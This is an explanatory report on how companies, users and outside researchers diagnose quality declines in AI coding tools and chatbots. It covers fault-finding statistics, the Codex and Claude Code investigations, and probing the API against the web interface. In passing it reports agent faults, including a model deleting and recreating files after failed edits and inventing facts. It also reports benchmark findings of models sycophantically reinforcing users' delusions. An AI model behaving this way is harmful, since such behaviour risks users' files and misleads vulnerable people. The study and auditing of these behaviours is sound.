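Two filters remove redundant rules. The program drops a long rule if a shorter one has a similar or higher lift, which is why it removes the last row. It also drops a short rule if a longer one covers nearly as many failures with a much higher lift. The pair of new app and older chip covers 1,100 of the 1,200 failures on older chips, so the engineer sees only the pair.

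A program that filtered out attributes with a low lift before combining them would have dropped the new app and never tested the pair. Facebook's program applies only the support threshold at the start, which is safe because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts.

In one Facebook dataset, 20 columns describing millions of server events had about 1,500 different values and produced tens of thousands of combinations. With a support threshold of 40%, any lift threshold from 2.7 to 7.9 left six rules. But that support threshold would miss a fault that caused a fifth of the failures, and lowering it makes the search slower and the list of rules longer.

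Microsoft's Adtributor, a program that looks for the causes of sudden changes in advertising revenue, deals with another problem, which is that a large group will contain most of the failures whatever the cause. Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Adtributor*, give an example in which revenue should have been $100 but was $50:

| Group | Share of the $50 drop | Share of expected revenue | Share of actual revenue | Surprise |
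|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center X | 94% | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| Three advertisers | 102% | 80% | 58% | 0.04 |
| Phones and tablets | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0.21 |

(The advertisers' share exceeds 100% because revenue from a fourth advertiser rose.) Data center X lost $47 of the $50, but only because nearly all revenue passed through it. Phones and tablets went from half of revenue to almost none, so they are the better lead. Adtributor measures this change with a formula, where p is an item's expected share of the total and q its actual share:

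surprise = ½ [p log₂(2p / (p + q)) + q log₂(2q / (p + q))]

Within each attribute, the program goes through the items from most to least surprising. It keeps each item that explains more than 10% of the change and stops once the kept items together explain more than 67%. It then ranks the attributes by total surprise and shows the top three.

Bhagwan and colleagues report that Adtributor was over 95% accurate on 128 alerts from two weeks of real data. In one case, the responsible attribute was the A/B test group, because two groups had an algorithm that showed more ads. But Adtributor examines only one attribute at a time. Combined causes were very rare in about a year of advertising alerts, while hosted models have many faults that occur only when a particular model is used with a particular harness. Facebook's method is better suited to these faults.

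### When several faults overlap

Anthropic had three bugs at once in August 2025, and a search that treats all failures as one problem can get stuck on the most common. Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), developed a method for separating bugs in ordinary software. Each copy of a program reports whether it failed and which of many conditions were true during the run, such as whether a variable was zero. For each condition the analysis calculates:

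increase = failure rate when the condition was true − failure rate when the program checked it

The subtraction removes conditions that accompany a failure without causing it. Suppose a program reaches a certain line only after something has gone fatally wrong, and that line always sets x to zero. Every run in which x is zero there will crash, but so will every run that reaches the line, so the increase is zero. In a coding tool, an error-recovery routine could similarly appear to cause failures because it runs only after something has gone wrong.

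The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. Discard every condition unless the 95% confidence interval for its increase lies entirely above zero.
2. Rank the rest by a score that rewards both a large increase and a large number of failures.
3. Take the top condition, delete every run in which it was true, and repeat with the remaining runs.

The score in step 2 needs both parts. Ranking only by the number of failures favors vague conditions that are weakly related to several bugs, and ranking only by the increase favors rare special cases of a single bug.

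Step 3 simulates fixing a bug to see which failures remain. In this invented example, 20% of requests to one type of server fail, a new app version has a separate fault, and other requests fail 1% of the time. Length itself doesn't cause failures, but half of all long requests go to the faulty servers.

| Attribute | Failure rate, all requests | Failure rate without the faulty servers |
|---|---|---|
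| Faulty server type | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | None left |
| Long request | 840 of 8,000 (10.5%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| New app version | 210 of 2,000 (10.5%) | 190 of 1,900 (10%) |

Long requests and the new app look equally suspicious at first. After the deletion, long requests fail at the normal rate, but the new app still fails ten times as often, so only the app's failures need a separate explanation.

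Liblit and colleagues tested the method by putting nine known bugs into a program that detects plagiarism and running it on about 32,000 random inputs. Seven of the bugs caused failures, and the first eight conditions on the final list included a strong indicator of each of the seven, even though the rarest occurred less than a tenth as often as the most common. In the music player Rhythmbox, the first step cut 857,384 conditions to 537, and the final list had 15.

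### The price of searching

If a company tests 100 harmless splits at the 5% significance level, it should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Also testing pairs of values produces many more false alarms. Twenty attributes with five values each give 100 single values and 4,750 pairs, and testing them all would produce about 240.

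The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result's p-value must be below 0.05% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% at most. Detecting a given difference as reliably as with a single test then takes about 2.4 times as much data. Testing all 4,850 values and pairs takes about 3.5 times as much, so the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. The correction has to count every split that anyone examined, including those that looked uninteresting.

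A company that wants leads to follow up may tolerate some false alarms. It can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. With 100 tests, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05%, and accepts the first k results. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the accepted results will be false alarms.

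A more direct remedy is to search one set of data and confirm the results on another. Suppose a search of 101 splits finds the one real fault and five false alarms. If the company retests those six candidates at the 5% level on data not used in the search, there is a 77% chance that all five false alarms will fail the second test. The new data also give a fairer estimate of the fault's size, since a search tends to pick out differences that chance has exaggerated.

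The two sets should contain different users, not just different requests. If one person with a broken setup sends 50 failing requests and half end up in each set, the second set will seem to confirm that the person's unusual attributes are linked to failure. Fresh data also can't remove a confounder. If people on an expensive plan send harder requests, their failure rate will be higher in both sets. Running identical requests with and without the suspected attribute is a better final test.

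### Simpson's paradox

Even a large, repeatable difference can point in the wrong direction. In Simpson's paradox, every subgroup shows a difference in one direction, but the pooled data show the opposite. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, a paper about experiments at Microsoft, warns that staged rollouts make this mistake easy.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day. It sends 1% of them to a new version on Friday and 50% on Saturday, when people happen to bring harder tasks.

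| Version | Friday failures | Saturday failures | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 19,800 of 990,000 (2.0%) | 25,000 of 500,000 (5.0%) | 44,800 of 1,490,000 (3.0%) |
| New | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) | 20,000 of 500,000 (4.0%) | 20,150 of 510,000 (4.0%) |

The new version is better on both days, but a search that pooled the days would flag it as worse, because 98% of its requests came on the harder day, compared with 34% of the old version's. The company assigned requests at random on each day, so it should calculate the difference for each day and average the results, which gives 0.75 percentage points in the new version's favor.

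Splitting the data further can also hide a failure. Suppose an update makes a coding tool summarize conversations too often, and each summary makes the model less accurate. If an analyst compares only sessions with the same number of summaries, the old and new versions will look equally good, because the update does its harm by increasing that number. Splitting by attributes fixed before the update, such as the day or the user's plan, doesn't cause this problem.

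### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding tool, on September 15, 2025. Over the following weeks, more and more people complained that Codex was getting worse. The company saw no sign of this in its main product statistics or its own use of the tool, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. Tibo published their findings on October 31.

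The engineers first made the complaints easier to trace. A new version of Codex's feedback command let users label a result as good, bad or a bug, and OpenAI could then trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. The Codex team used new internal tools to sort through more than 100 reports a day.

They also removed more than 60 feature flags and moved all staff onto the customers' setup, so that fewer things could differ between users. A dedicated group then spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

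For part of this work, the team searched over attributes by training statistical models to relate them to hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product. The attributes were the AI model, the version of the client (the part of Codex that runs on the user's computer), operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. The rest of the work was mostly direct testing and reading code.

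| Suspect | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, with some support from the retention models |
| Conversation summaries | More sessions used them over time, and accuracy fell with each one |
| Sampler | A bug behind mid-sentence language switches, in under 0.25% of sessions |
| File edits | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which is risky if something interrupts it |
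| Slow tasks | Response times had improved overall, but the model sometimes retried commands with longer and longer time limits |
| Client versions | No decline in any version from 0.40 on |
| Prompt changes and web search | No contribution to a decline |
| API software | Only two extra line breaks, after a review of over 100 code changes |
| Users' setups | More external tools over time, although simpler setups work better |

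OpenAI retired the older machines and improved how Codex handles repeated summaries. It found no single large cause and attributed the complaints to smaller faults and to changes in how people used Codex.

Changes in use can lower quality even if the software stays the same. Suppose a summary raises a session's chance of failure by 10 percentage points, and the share of sessions with a summary grows from 10% to 30%. The overall failure rate then rises by 2 points.

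### How far to trust the conclusion

Tibo's wording is careful, since failing to find a large cause doesn't mean none existed. The direct tests are the strongest evidence because they gave the same tasks to different machines and versions. But Tibo doesn't say how many tasks were used, so it is unclear how small a decline the tests could have detected. The slight weakness of the older hardware could have been a false alarm among many comparisons, though the agreement between the tests and the retention models makes this less likely.

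Retention is a distant proxy for quality. Someone who gets a bad answer may leave, but may also come straight back to try again, so a measure of use can improve because the product got worse. Kohavi (2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug produced very poor results and distinct queries per user rose by over 10%. Revenue per user rose by over 30%, according to a passage from the same paper that glinden (2012) quotes on a blog.

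Rare faults also have little effect on retention. If half of all users normally return within some period, and a bug in 0.25% of sessions halves that rate for the people it hits, the overall figure falls by only 0.06 percentage points. A search can find such a fault if it is concentrated in sessions that share a recorded attribute. Tibo's list of attributes doesn't include the number of summaries in a session, which turned out to matter. The team learned about that problem from user feedback and tests.

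Removing 60 flags at once simplified the system and ended any harm those flags were causing. But OpenAI could no longer compare users with and without each flag, so if complaints had fallen sharply the next day, it couldn't have told which flag was responsible.

The company could instead have turned each flag off for a separate random half of users. Because the 60 splits would be independent, every user would contribute to all 60 comparisons. About three false alarms would be expected at the 5% level. This would have taken longer and left half the users exposed to any harmful flag, so removing all the flags was a reasonable way to fix the product quickly. A company can keep some of the evidence by first recording which users had which flags, along with those users' results.

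Moving staff onto the customers' setup had a similar drawback, since it ended comparisons between the two groups, but employees were never a good control group. After the move, they could run into the same faults as customers, as long as they worked on similar computers.

### A fault in the Codex client

One fault that depended on the user's computer remained after the investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) traces it to a security measure that OpenAI added to the Codex client on September 30, 2025 and released the next day in version 0.43.0. Before the client started, the measure deleted settings that tell programs where to find shared libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many programs need. As a result, commands that Codex ran on the user's machine also lacked those settings.

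Most people noticed nothing because their programs still found the libraries. The fault affected some users with libraries in unusual places, including people who ran calculations on GPUs or worked on scientific computing clusters. Instead of crashing, their programs often silently switched to slower libraries or ran calculations on the CPU instead of the GPU, so Codex seemed slow for no visible reason.

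Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, along with a simple test, which is to print the settings in an ordinary terminal and then have Codex run the same command. If the values appear in the terminal but not inside Codex, Codex has removed them. In Fitch's benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an 11-fold difference. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but doesn't give the timings behind them.

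OpenAI merged a correction the next day. According to the note with the *fix*, the company had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. The note also cites an earlier report from users, so Fitch's was not the first. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than 10 times and thanked Fitch for the investigation.

The bug slowed programs on the user's computer but didn't affect the model or its servers, and it can't explain complaints from before October 1. Fitch therefore overstates its role by presenting it as the cause that OpenAI's team had failed to find. It could still have contributed to one of the October findings. A command that takes 11 times as long is more likely to hit its time limit, and the model may then retry it with a longer limit, as the team had seen in some conversations. OpenAI's notes don't connect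 the bug to that finding.

The team had tested every client version from 0.40 onwards, including the last versions without the fault and the first with it. If the test machines kept their libraries in the usual places, or the test tasks never used the affected libraries, the results would have been the same before and after the change. Engineers who ran development builds of the client couldn't have seen the fault either, because the security measure was active only in release builds.

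The fault would also have been hard to find with a search by client version. Suppose 2% of users have the unusual setup, and version 0.43.0 raises the share of their tasks that time out from 5% to 30%. Across all users of that version, the share rises only to 5.5%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A search over pairs of attributes could find the sixfold rise among users with both the new version and the unusual setup, but only if the log recorded whether each user's computer relied on those library settings.

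## What users can infer from their own logs during a partial rollout

Fitch could find the fault in the Codex client without OpenAI's help because it happened on the user's computer. When a fault is on the company's servers, or in a prompt that only some accounts receive, a user has less evidence. But coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex save a detailed log of each session on the user's machine, and in 2026 several people used their logs to investigate a suspected decline.

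### What a user doesn't know

During a staged rollout or an A/B test, users rarely know which version they have. Suppose an update has reached 10% of users and gives 60% of them a bad week, while 10% of everyone else also has a bad week. Out of 1,000 users, 60 have a bad week with the update and 90 have one without it. Someone who has a bad week is therefore more likely to be on the old version, even though the update makes a bad week six times as likely.

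Users also can't see other people's results, except in forum posts, which come mostly from people with complaints, and they have only a partial list of what else changed. Fortune (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the changelog had listed Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort, but a changelog doesn't necessarily include experiments or server changes.

Users have a record of their own work over time. Comparing their logs from before and after a date rules out differences between people as an explanation, but not other things that changed around that date. A single user usually has no comparison group for a difference-in-differences calculation.

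### An analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a GitHub issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". It drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The issue is based on an analysis of 6,852 sessions from four systems-programming projects, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 reasoning blocks, from January 30 to April 1. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the full text of the analysis, with a note that Claude produced it from benvanik's own data.

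The analysis linked worse work to a rollout that hid the text of the model's reasoning:

| Date in 2026 | Reasoning blocks with hidden text |
|---|---|
| January 30 to March 4 | 0% |
| March 5 | 1.5% |
| March 7 | 24.7% |
| March 8 | 58.4% |
| March 10–11 | Over 99% |
| From March 12 | 100% |

A separate complaint about quality dated from March 8, the day the hidden share passed half.

After the text disappeared, each block still contained a signature, a long string of characters whose length the analysis used to estimate how much the model was reasoning. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the signature holds the model's encrypted reasoning and that only Anthropic has the key. Longer reasoning should produce a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the two lengths had a correlation of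 0.971. The published estimates imply about 0.38 characters of text per signature character, so a 1,560-character signature corresponds to about 589 characters of text.

| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of reasoning |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| March 1–5 | 560 |
| From March 12 | 600 |

This method is reasonable, but it was calibrated only on blocks with visible text. If Anthropic changed what it puts in a signature when it began hiding the text, the estimates for hidden text would be wrong. According to McCanna, the visible text was also only a summary, so the method estimates the length of a summary, which is only an indirect measure of the amount of reasoning.

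The analysis also counted what the model did:

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

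A model that edits a file without reading it can insert new code between a function and the comment that explains it, or duplicate something that already exists elsewhere. Besides reading less, the model rewrote whole files more often instead of making small edits.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that the rollout affected only the display. He said that hiding the reasoning let Claude Code skip the wait for summaries of it and didn't change the model's reasoning or its budget. He added that locally saved transcripts would lack the reasoning text, so Claude's analysis of them might have wrongly indicated that the model had stopped reasoning.

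Cherny pointed to two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn, became the default on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6. The default effort fell to medium on March 3 (Anthropic's later account gives March 4). Cherny said that users were notified of the lower effort in a dialog, but one developer replied that they hadn't noticed until output quality collapsed, and that they lost perhaps a day of work.

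In a later reply, bcherny reported on five transcripts from another user. Anthropic's records showed that every request in this user's sessions was sent at high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for an API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause and suggested turning it off. The user did so and soon reported more bad sessions, but someone else said that turning it off had made a huge difference. Neither gave failure rates. The further bad sessions show that the workaround was not a complete fix, but it could still have made such sessions rarer.

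### Good evidence of a decline, weak evidence for its cause

The logs are good evidence that this user's results got worse. Several measures moved in the same direction by large amounts, and a program can count reads and edits without relying on anyone's opinion.

However, the decline began too early for the rollout to be its main cause. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the week after, more than two weeks before any text was hidden. Over four fifths of the drop from 6.6 to 2.0 had already appeared in the period ending March 7. The estimated reasoning length was 560 characters in the first days of March and 600 once all the text was hidden. If hiding the text had reduced the reasoning, the second figure should have been clearly lower.

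Cherny's warning about missing text doesn't explain the decline either, because the text was still visible in February. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but it came with a new model, so the user may have got new weights at about the same time. The analysis doesn't separate results by model. The three faults that Anthropic later identified began on March 4, so they could have made things worse in March but couldn't have started a decline in February.

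The user's work was changing too. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March between five and more than ten, across ten projects. Someone supervising ten sessions can't guide each one as closely, and new projects may need different amounts of reading. Judging from the percentages in the table, the first period also had only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,400 in the second, so the baseline may reflect a few unusual tasks.

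To stop the model from giving up early, benvanik wrote a script that looks for phrases such as "should I continue?" and makes the model carry on. The script intervened 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik wrote it in response to the problem, and added each phrase after a particular incident. If the script didn't exist in February, a count of zero for that month isn't evidence that the problem was absent then. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison.

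The analysis also reports an 80-fold rise in API requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But it counts 5,608 user prompts in February, and answering a prompt normally takes at least one request. The February total must be missing many requests, so the true increase was probably much smaller.

Another claim, that Anthropic had begun rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, depends on very small samples. The analysis takes as a sign of this that the median signature length in the best hour of the day was 2.6 times that in the worst hour before March 8, and 8.8 times afterwards. But the best hour after March 8 had only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the later ratio is also 2.6.

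### A comparison the logs would have allowed

Between March 5 and 11, some of benvanik's reasoning blocks had hidden text and some did not. A rollout that assigns versions by user ID would normally switch a person over all at once. This one may have assigned them by session or by request, or some of benvanik's sessions may still have been running an older client.

On March 8 about 58% of blocks were hidden and 42% were visible, which allowed a comparison of their signature lengths within a single day and project. The hidden blocks should have shorter signatures if hiding the text reduced the reasoning, and signatures of similar length if the change affected only the display. The analysis doesn't report this comparison. It would have been imperfect, because an older client might differ in other ways, but it would have ruled out the February changes as an explanation.

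agent-hypervisor-ai's *Thinking Depth Regression* concludes that the hidden text was probably a display change, as Anthropic said, and that the decline in quality was nevertheless real. The dates support both conclusions. The rollout still mattered to the investigation because it removed the most direct measure of reasoning. After March 12, a program that counted visible reasoning would have found none, however much the model was doing.

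Codex users had the same problem on July 9, 2026, when summaries of the model's reasoning disappeared from Codex. The API still provided them, according to the forum post *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* (2026). Anyone tracking the amount of summary text in Codex would have seen it drop sharply that day, even if the model was reasoning as much as before.

Cherny's reply also let users run their own experiments, because each of the three changes had a setting that reversed it. A user can toss a coin before each session to decide whether adaptive thinking is on, then record whether the session went badly. If half of the sessions go badly with one setting and a fifth with the other, about 40 sessions with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same method would test whether hiding the reasoning affects the work.

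### A test in which the user knew the cohort

A few weeks before Laurenzo filed the issue, a user traced a change in Claude Code's plan mode to a specific experiment. In plan mode, Claude Code sets out its approach and waits for approval before it writes any code. *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* (ramoz, 2026) reports that the plans once included an explanation of their context but had shrunk to short lists of bullet points.

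*Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that the explanation was in the client software, which contained an experiment with four variants called null, trim, cut and cap. The strictest, cap, limited plans to 40 lines and banned background sections and paragraphs of prose. When the user left plan mode, the client reported the assigned variant, the plan's length and whether the user had approved the plan. Users received no notice of the test and had no setting to opt out.

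A Claude Code engineer then confirmed in a public discussion that ramoz was in the strictest group, with the 40-line limit, and that the test covered thousands of users. The test checked whether shorter plans would make people reach their usage limits less often without making results worse. Early data showed little effect on how often people reached their limits, so the engineer had ended the test.

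The variant's instructions would explain the changes that ramoz saw, including the missing context, and the company confirmed the assignment. This combination is much stronger evidence about a cause than the timing of a decline, because few other explanations would account for it.

Users who know their cohort may still not know the test's purpose or effects. According to the article about the discovery, the recorded data suggested that Anthropic wanted to see whether people approve shorter plans faster, but the engineer gave a different purpose. It is also unclear whether the shorter plans led to worse code. ramoz found them harder to understand and trust but published no measurements. One way to check is to compare how often the finished code failed its tests before, during and after the experiment.

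### A public change that few people received

On April 22, 2026, Anthropic's public pricing page showed Claude Code only on the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. The day before, the $20 Pro plan had also included it. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, wrote that this was a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and that existing subscribers would keep their access. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) didn't believe the 2% figure at first, because everyone he asked was seeing the new page and the Internet Archive had already saved a copy of it.

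Both observations could be correct. Avasare later said that Anthropic had changed the public page and documentation by mistake, so everyone could see the new price table whether or not they were in the test. Seeing it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which cohort a person was in. Existing subscribers couldn't learn anything about the test's size by checking their accounts, because the test applied only to new customers.

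The useful evidence would have been what new customers could buy. If 2% of them were in the test, a user would have had to check 35 new customers for an even chance of finding at least one who was in it, and 149 for a 95% chance. So a few friends who all signed up normally would have been weak evidence that there was no test.

Anthropic restored the page within hours. Avasare mentioned only the reversal of the page and the documentation, and Willison wondered whether the test was still running. What a page shows is weak evidence of whether a test has ended or whether a particular user is in it.

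### GPT-5.5 and the number 516

In late June 2026, a developer called vguptaa45 reported a pattern in Codex's logs that a person could easily miss in ordinary use. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes the audit of 390,195 responses in 865 sessions. The model had used exactly 516 reasoning tokens in 3,363 of those responses.

| Model | Published rate of exactly 516 reasoning tokens |
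|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% |

The published rates, 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for all other models together, must be shares of a smaller set than all responses, perhaps those with at least 516 reasoning tokens. The 3,363 cases are only 0.86% of all responses, and an overall rate can't be lower than the rates of both groups it combines. The 44.0% figure therefore doesn't mean that 44% of GPT-5.5's answers in Codex were affected.

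The cluster is still unlikely to be chance, because reasoning lengths normally vary and thousands of responses stopped at exactly the same number. Smaller clusters at 1,034 and 1,552 tokens make chance even less likely, because the three numbers are exactly 518 apart. Some commenters suggested that the system caps reasoning length in fixed steps and applies the lowest cap to tasks it classifies as easy. The spacing fits this idea but doesn't show whether the cap comes from the weights or the serving software.

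Another user, nsingh2, gave the model the same hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at 516 reasoning tokens and gave wrong answers. The other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were all correct. If reasoning length were unrelated to correctness, the chance that the four wrong answers would be the four short runs is 1 in 210. Repeating one problem also removes a confounder in the original logs, where the runs with short reasoning may have involved a different kind of task. However, the test covered only one problem, which was chosen because it was hard.

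The monthly rate is harder to interpret. It was 4.25% in April, 53.30% in May and 35.84% in June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 (Vaughan, 2026, *GPT-5.5 Drops*), so much of the jump in May could reflect the developer's switch to the new model. The jump isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 got worse after its release.

On May 15, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, wrote that the team was investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse in Codex "for some users". The next day he said the team had fixed two issues that could explain the reports, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Nobody has published evidence that either issue caused the clusters. The rate was still high in June, so the fixes didn't remove the clusters.

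By July 9, OpenAI had not published a conclusion about the 516-token pattern. Users reported that adding "THIS IS HARD" to a prompt restored longer reasoning. That would fit a system that misjudges difficulty, but the phrase might lengthen reasoning whatever had cut it short. A user could test the reported effect by running the same problem many times with and without the phrase, in random order. vguptaa45 was careful not to claim that the logs proved a hidden cutoff.

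### What to record and what to claim

Users can't reconstruct most of this information after a decline, so it helps to start recording before one:

| What to record | How it helps |
|---|---|
| The time of each session, with its time zone | Matches results to releases and status notices |
| The model, client version and reasoning effort | Separates changes that arrived close together |
| Any experiment or variant named in the client's files or logs | May identify the cohort |
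| Changes to your own instructions, tools, projects and number of sessions | Shows whether your work changed first |
| Token counts, file reads and edits in good sessions as well as bad ones | Gives a baseline and a denominator |
| Results on a fixed set of tasks, each run several times | Keeps the difficulty constant |
| The feedback ID of each bad session | Lets the company look up what the user can't see |

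Logs are more useful when they keep individual values as well as averages. In nsingh2's test, the ten runs averaged roughly 4,400 reasoning tokens, but none of them came near that length. A chart of all the lengths would have shown the cluster at once. Users who write a new script to count a failure can run it on their old logs too.

Feedback IDs let Cherny check another user's effort setting, much as the feedback command Tibo describes helped OpenAI trace complaints about Codex.

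If a user suspects that a client version is causing a problem, switching back and forth between versions is a better test than comparing two dates. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user of a Google coding tool had long tasks cut off after an update. The problem disappeared when the user went back to the previous version, returned when they reinstalled the update, and disappeared again when they went back once more. If the problem had been equally likely to be present or absent after each switch, regardless of the version, all three results would match this pattern by chance one time in eight. More switches would make a chance match less likely. The test can't show whether the fault is in the client's code, because a server may treat requests from different versions differently.

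What a user can reasonably claim depends on the comparison:

| Evidence | Reasonable claim |
|---|---|
| A few bad answers | "These answers were wrong," with the examples |
| A lasting drop on the same tasks | "My results got worse around this date" |
| A drop that began with a known change | "This change is a possible cause," with a list of the others |
| Repeated or randomized switching that changes the failure rate | "This setting or version affects my results" |
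| A known variant whose instructions match the new behavior | "This experiment probably changed what I saw" |
| The same, with the company's confirmation | "I was in this experiment, and it changed this behavior" |

None of these claims says how many other users have the problem, or why the company made the change.

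## What outside researchers can learn by probing several interfaces over time

Outside researchers can put the same questions to several interfaces on a schedule. One user's logs are harder to compare over time because that person's work changes from week to week. With repeated questions, researchers can find out roughly when the answers changed and whether the change occurred everywhere or only in one product, but they still can't see the company's prompts, routers or release logs.

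### Fixed questions, several accounts

Researchers keep the prompts the same throughout, so a change in the answers can't come from a change in the questions. They send each prompt to both the API and the web interface, several times each because answers to the same prompt vary by chance. They also ask control questions whose answers shouldn't change. If those answers change too, the cause is probably general, such as a malfunction or a mistake in the researchers' scoring program.

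Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the matching APIs on nine benchmarks. Their program waited until every browser and API session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to fall between the browser and API submissions. They asked every question in a new chat with memory off, and rotated the five trials among accounts with the same plan and visible settings.

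Using several accounts helps because a staged rollout may miss any one of them. If a change has reached 10% of users, a single account has a 10% chance of having it, while a set of 20 accounts has an 88% chance of including at least one that does. Researchers should report each account's results separately, since an average over 20 accounts would obscure a change in two of them. The accounts should also belong to different organizations, in case the company assigns versions by organization.

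### Why one comparison isn't enough

Wang and colleagues found that the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the web interfaces on average. The gap reached 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, but the web interface did better in some other comparisons. The researchers tried to make the API behave like the web interface by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts, but this reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points in the five systems where they could try it. They also changed the sampling settings, which had no significant effect on accuracy. The rest of the gap could come from hidden instructions, the serving software or different weights, because the companies don't reveal which checkpoint answers a web request.

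A gap between the API and the web on a single day is therefore normal, and isn't evidence that anything has changed. Measuring the gap on two dates and subtracting removes any part that stays constant, but the gap may change when a new model arrives. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same 50 health questions from ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, 98% of ChatGPT's answers invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% for ChatGPT and 99% for the API. The GPT-5.4 tests also used web search and longer reasoning, so the new weights may not be the only reason for the reversal.

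Researchers also can't assume that the API stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. It compared results from October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's from August, using the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed harmful behaviors through the API, such as reinforcing a delusion, about ten times as often as protective ones. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's API results barely changed, so a change in the grading is an unlikely explanation. The samples were small, though, and researchers should expect that GPT-5 endpoint to change, because its name ends in "latest" and OpenAI offers it for testing the model used in ChatGPT.

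### Grok's rating of a pseudo-scientific claim

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) followed one claim across both interfaces for almost four months. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how well science supports a statement that presents migration and "mixing" as a threat to the solidarity of peoples with a common ancestry. The statement starts from mainstream ideas about altruism among relatives and extends them to ethnonationalist conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The two controls were an accurate summary of natural selection and a claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built through exercise.

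For the API tests, a program sent each prompt 20 to 30 times at temperature zero. The researchers did the web tests by hand on the free interfaces, with two accounts per model in different browsers and a new chat for each run. The table shows the average ratings for Grok.

| Test dates | Model name | API | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3, 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| November 8–11, 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
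| November 23–24, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| February 14–15, 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |

Between the first two tests, Grok 4's web rating jumped while its API rating stayed the same. The difference-in-differences is:

(71.0 − 33.2) − (24.8 − 24.8) = 37.8 points

Chance is unlikely to explain a jump this large. The first web ratings ranged from 10 to 92, with a standard deviation of 30.6. If there were 15 ratings, as in the February web test, chance would typically move their average by about 8 points.

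The result rules out a change that affected both interfaces equally. If xAI had given both interfaces new weights that rated the claim higher under any prompt, the API rating would have risen too. The researchers' own wording and scoring can't explain the jump either, unless the researchers treated the two interfaces differently. xAI may have changed only the web interface, or it may have given both interfaces new weights that rated the claim higher only under the web prompt.

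A new system prompt is one possible explanation. On November 7, Elon Musk reposted a message that cited internal xAI sources about an update to Grok's prompts. The date is consistent with this explanation, but xAI published no documentation of what changed.

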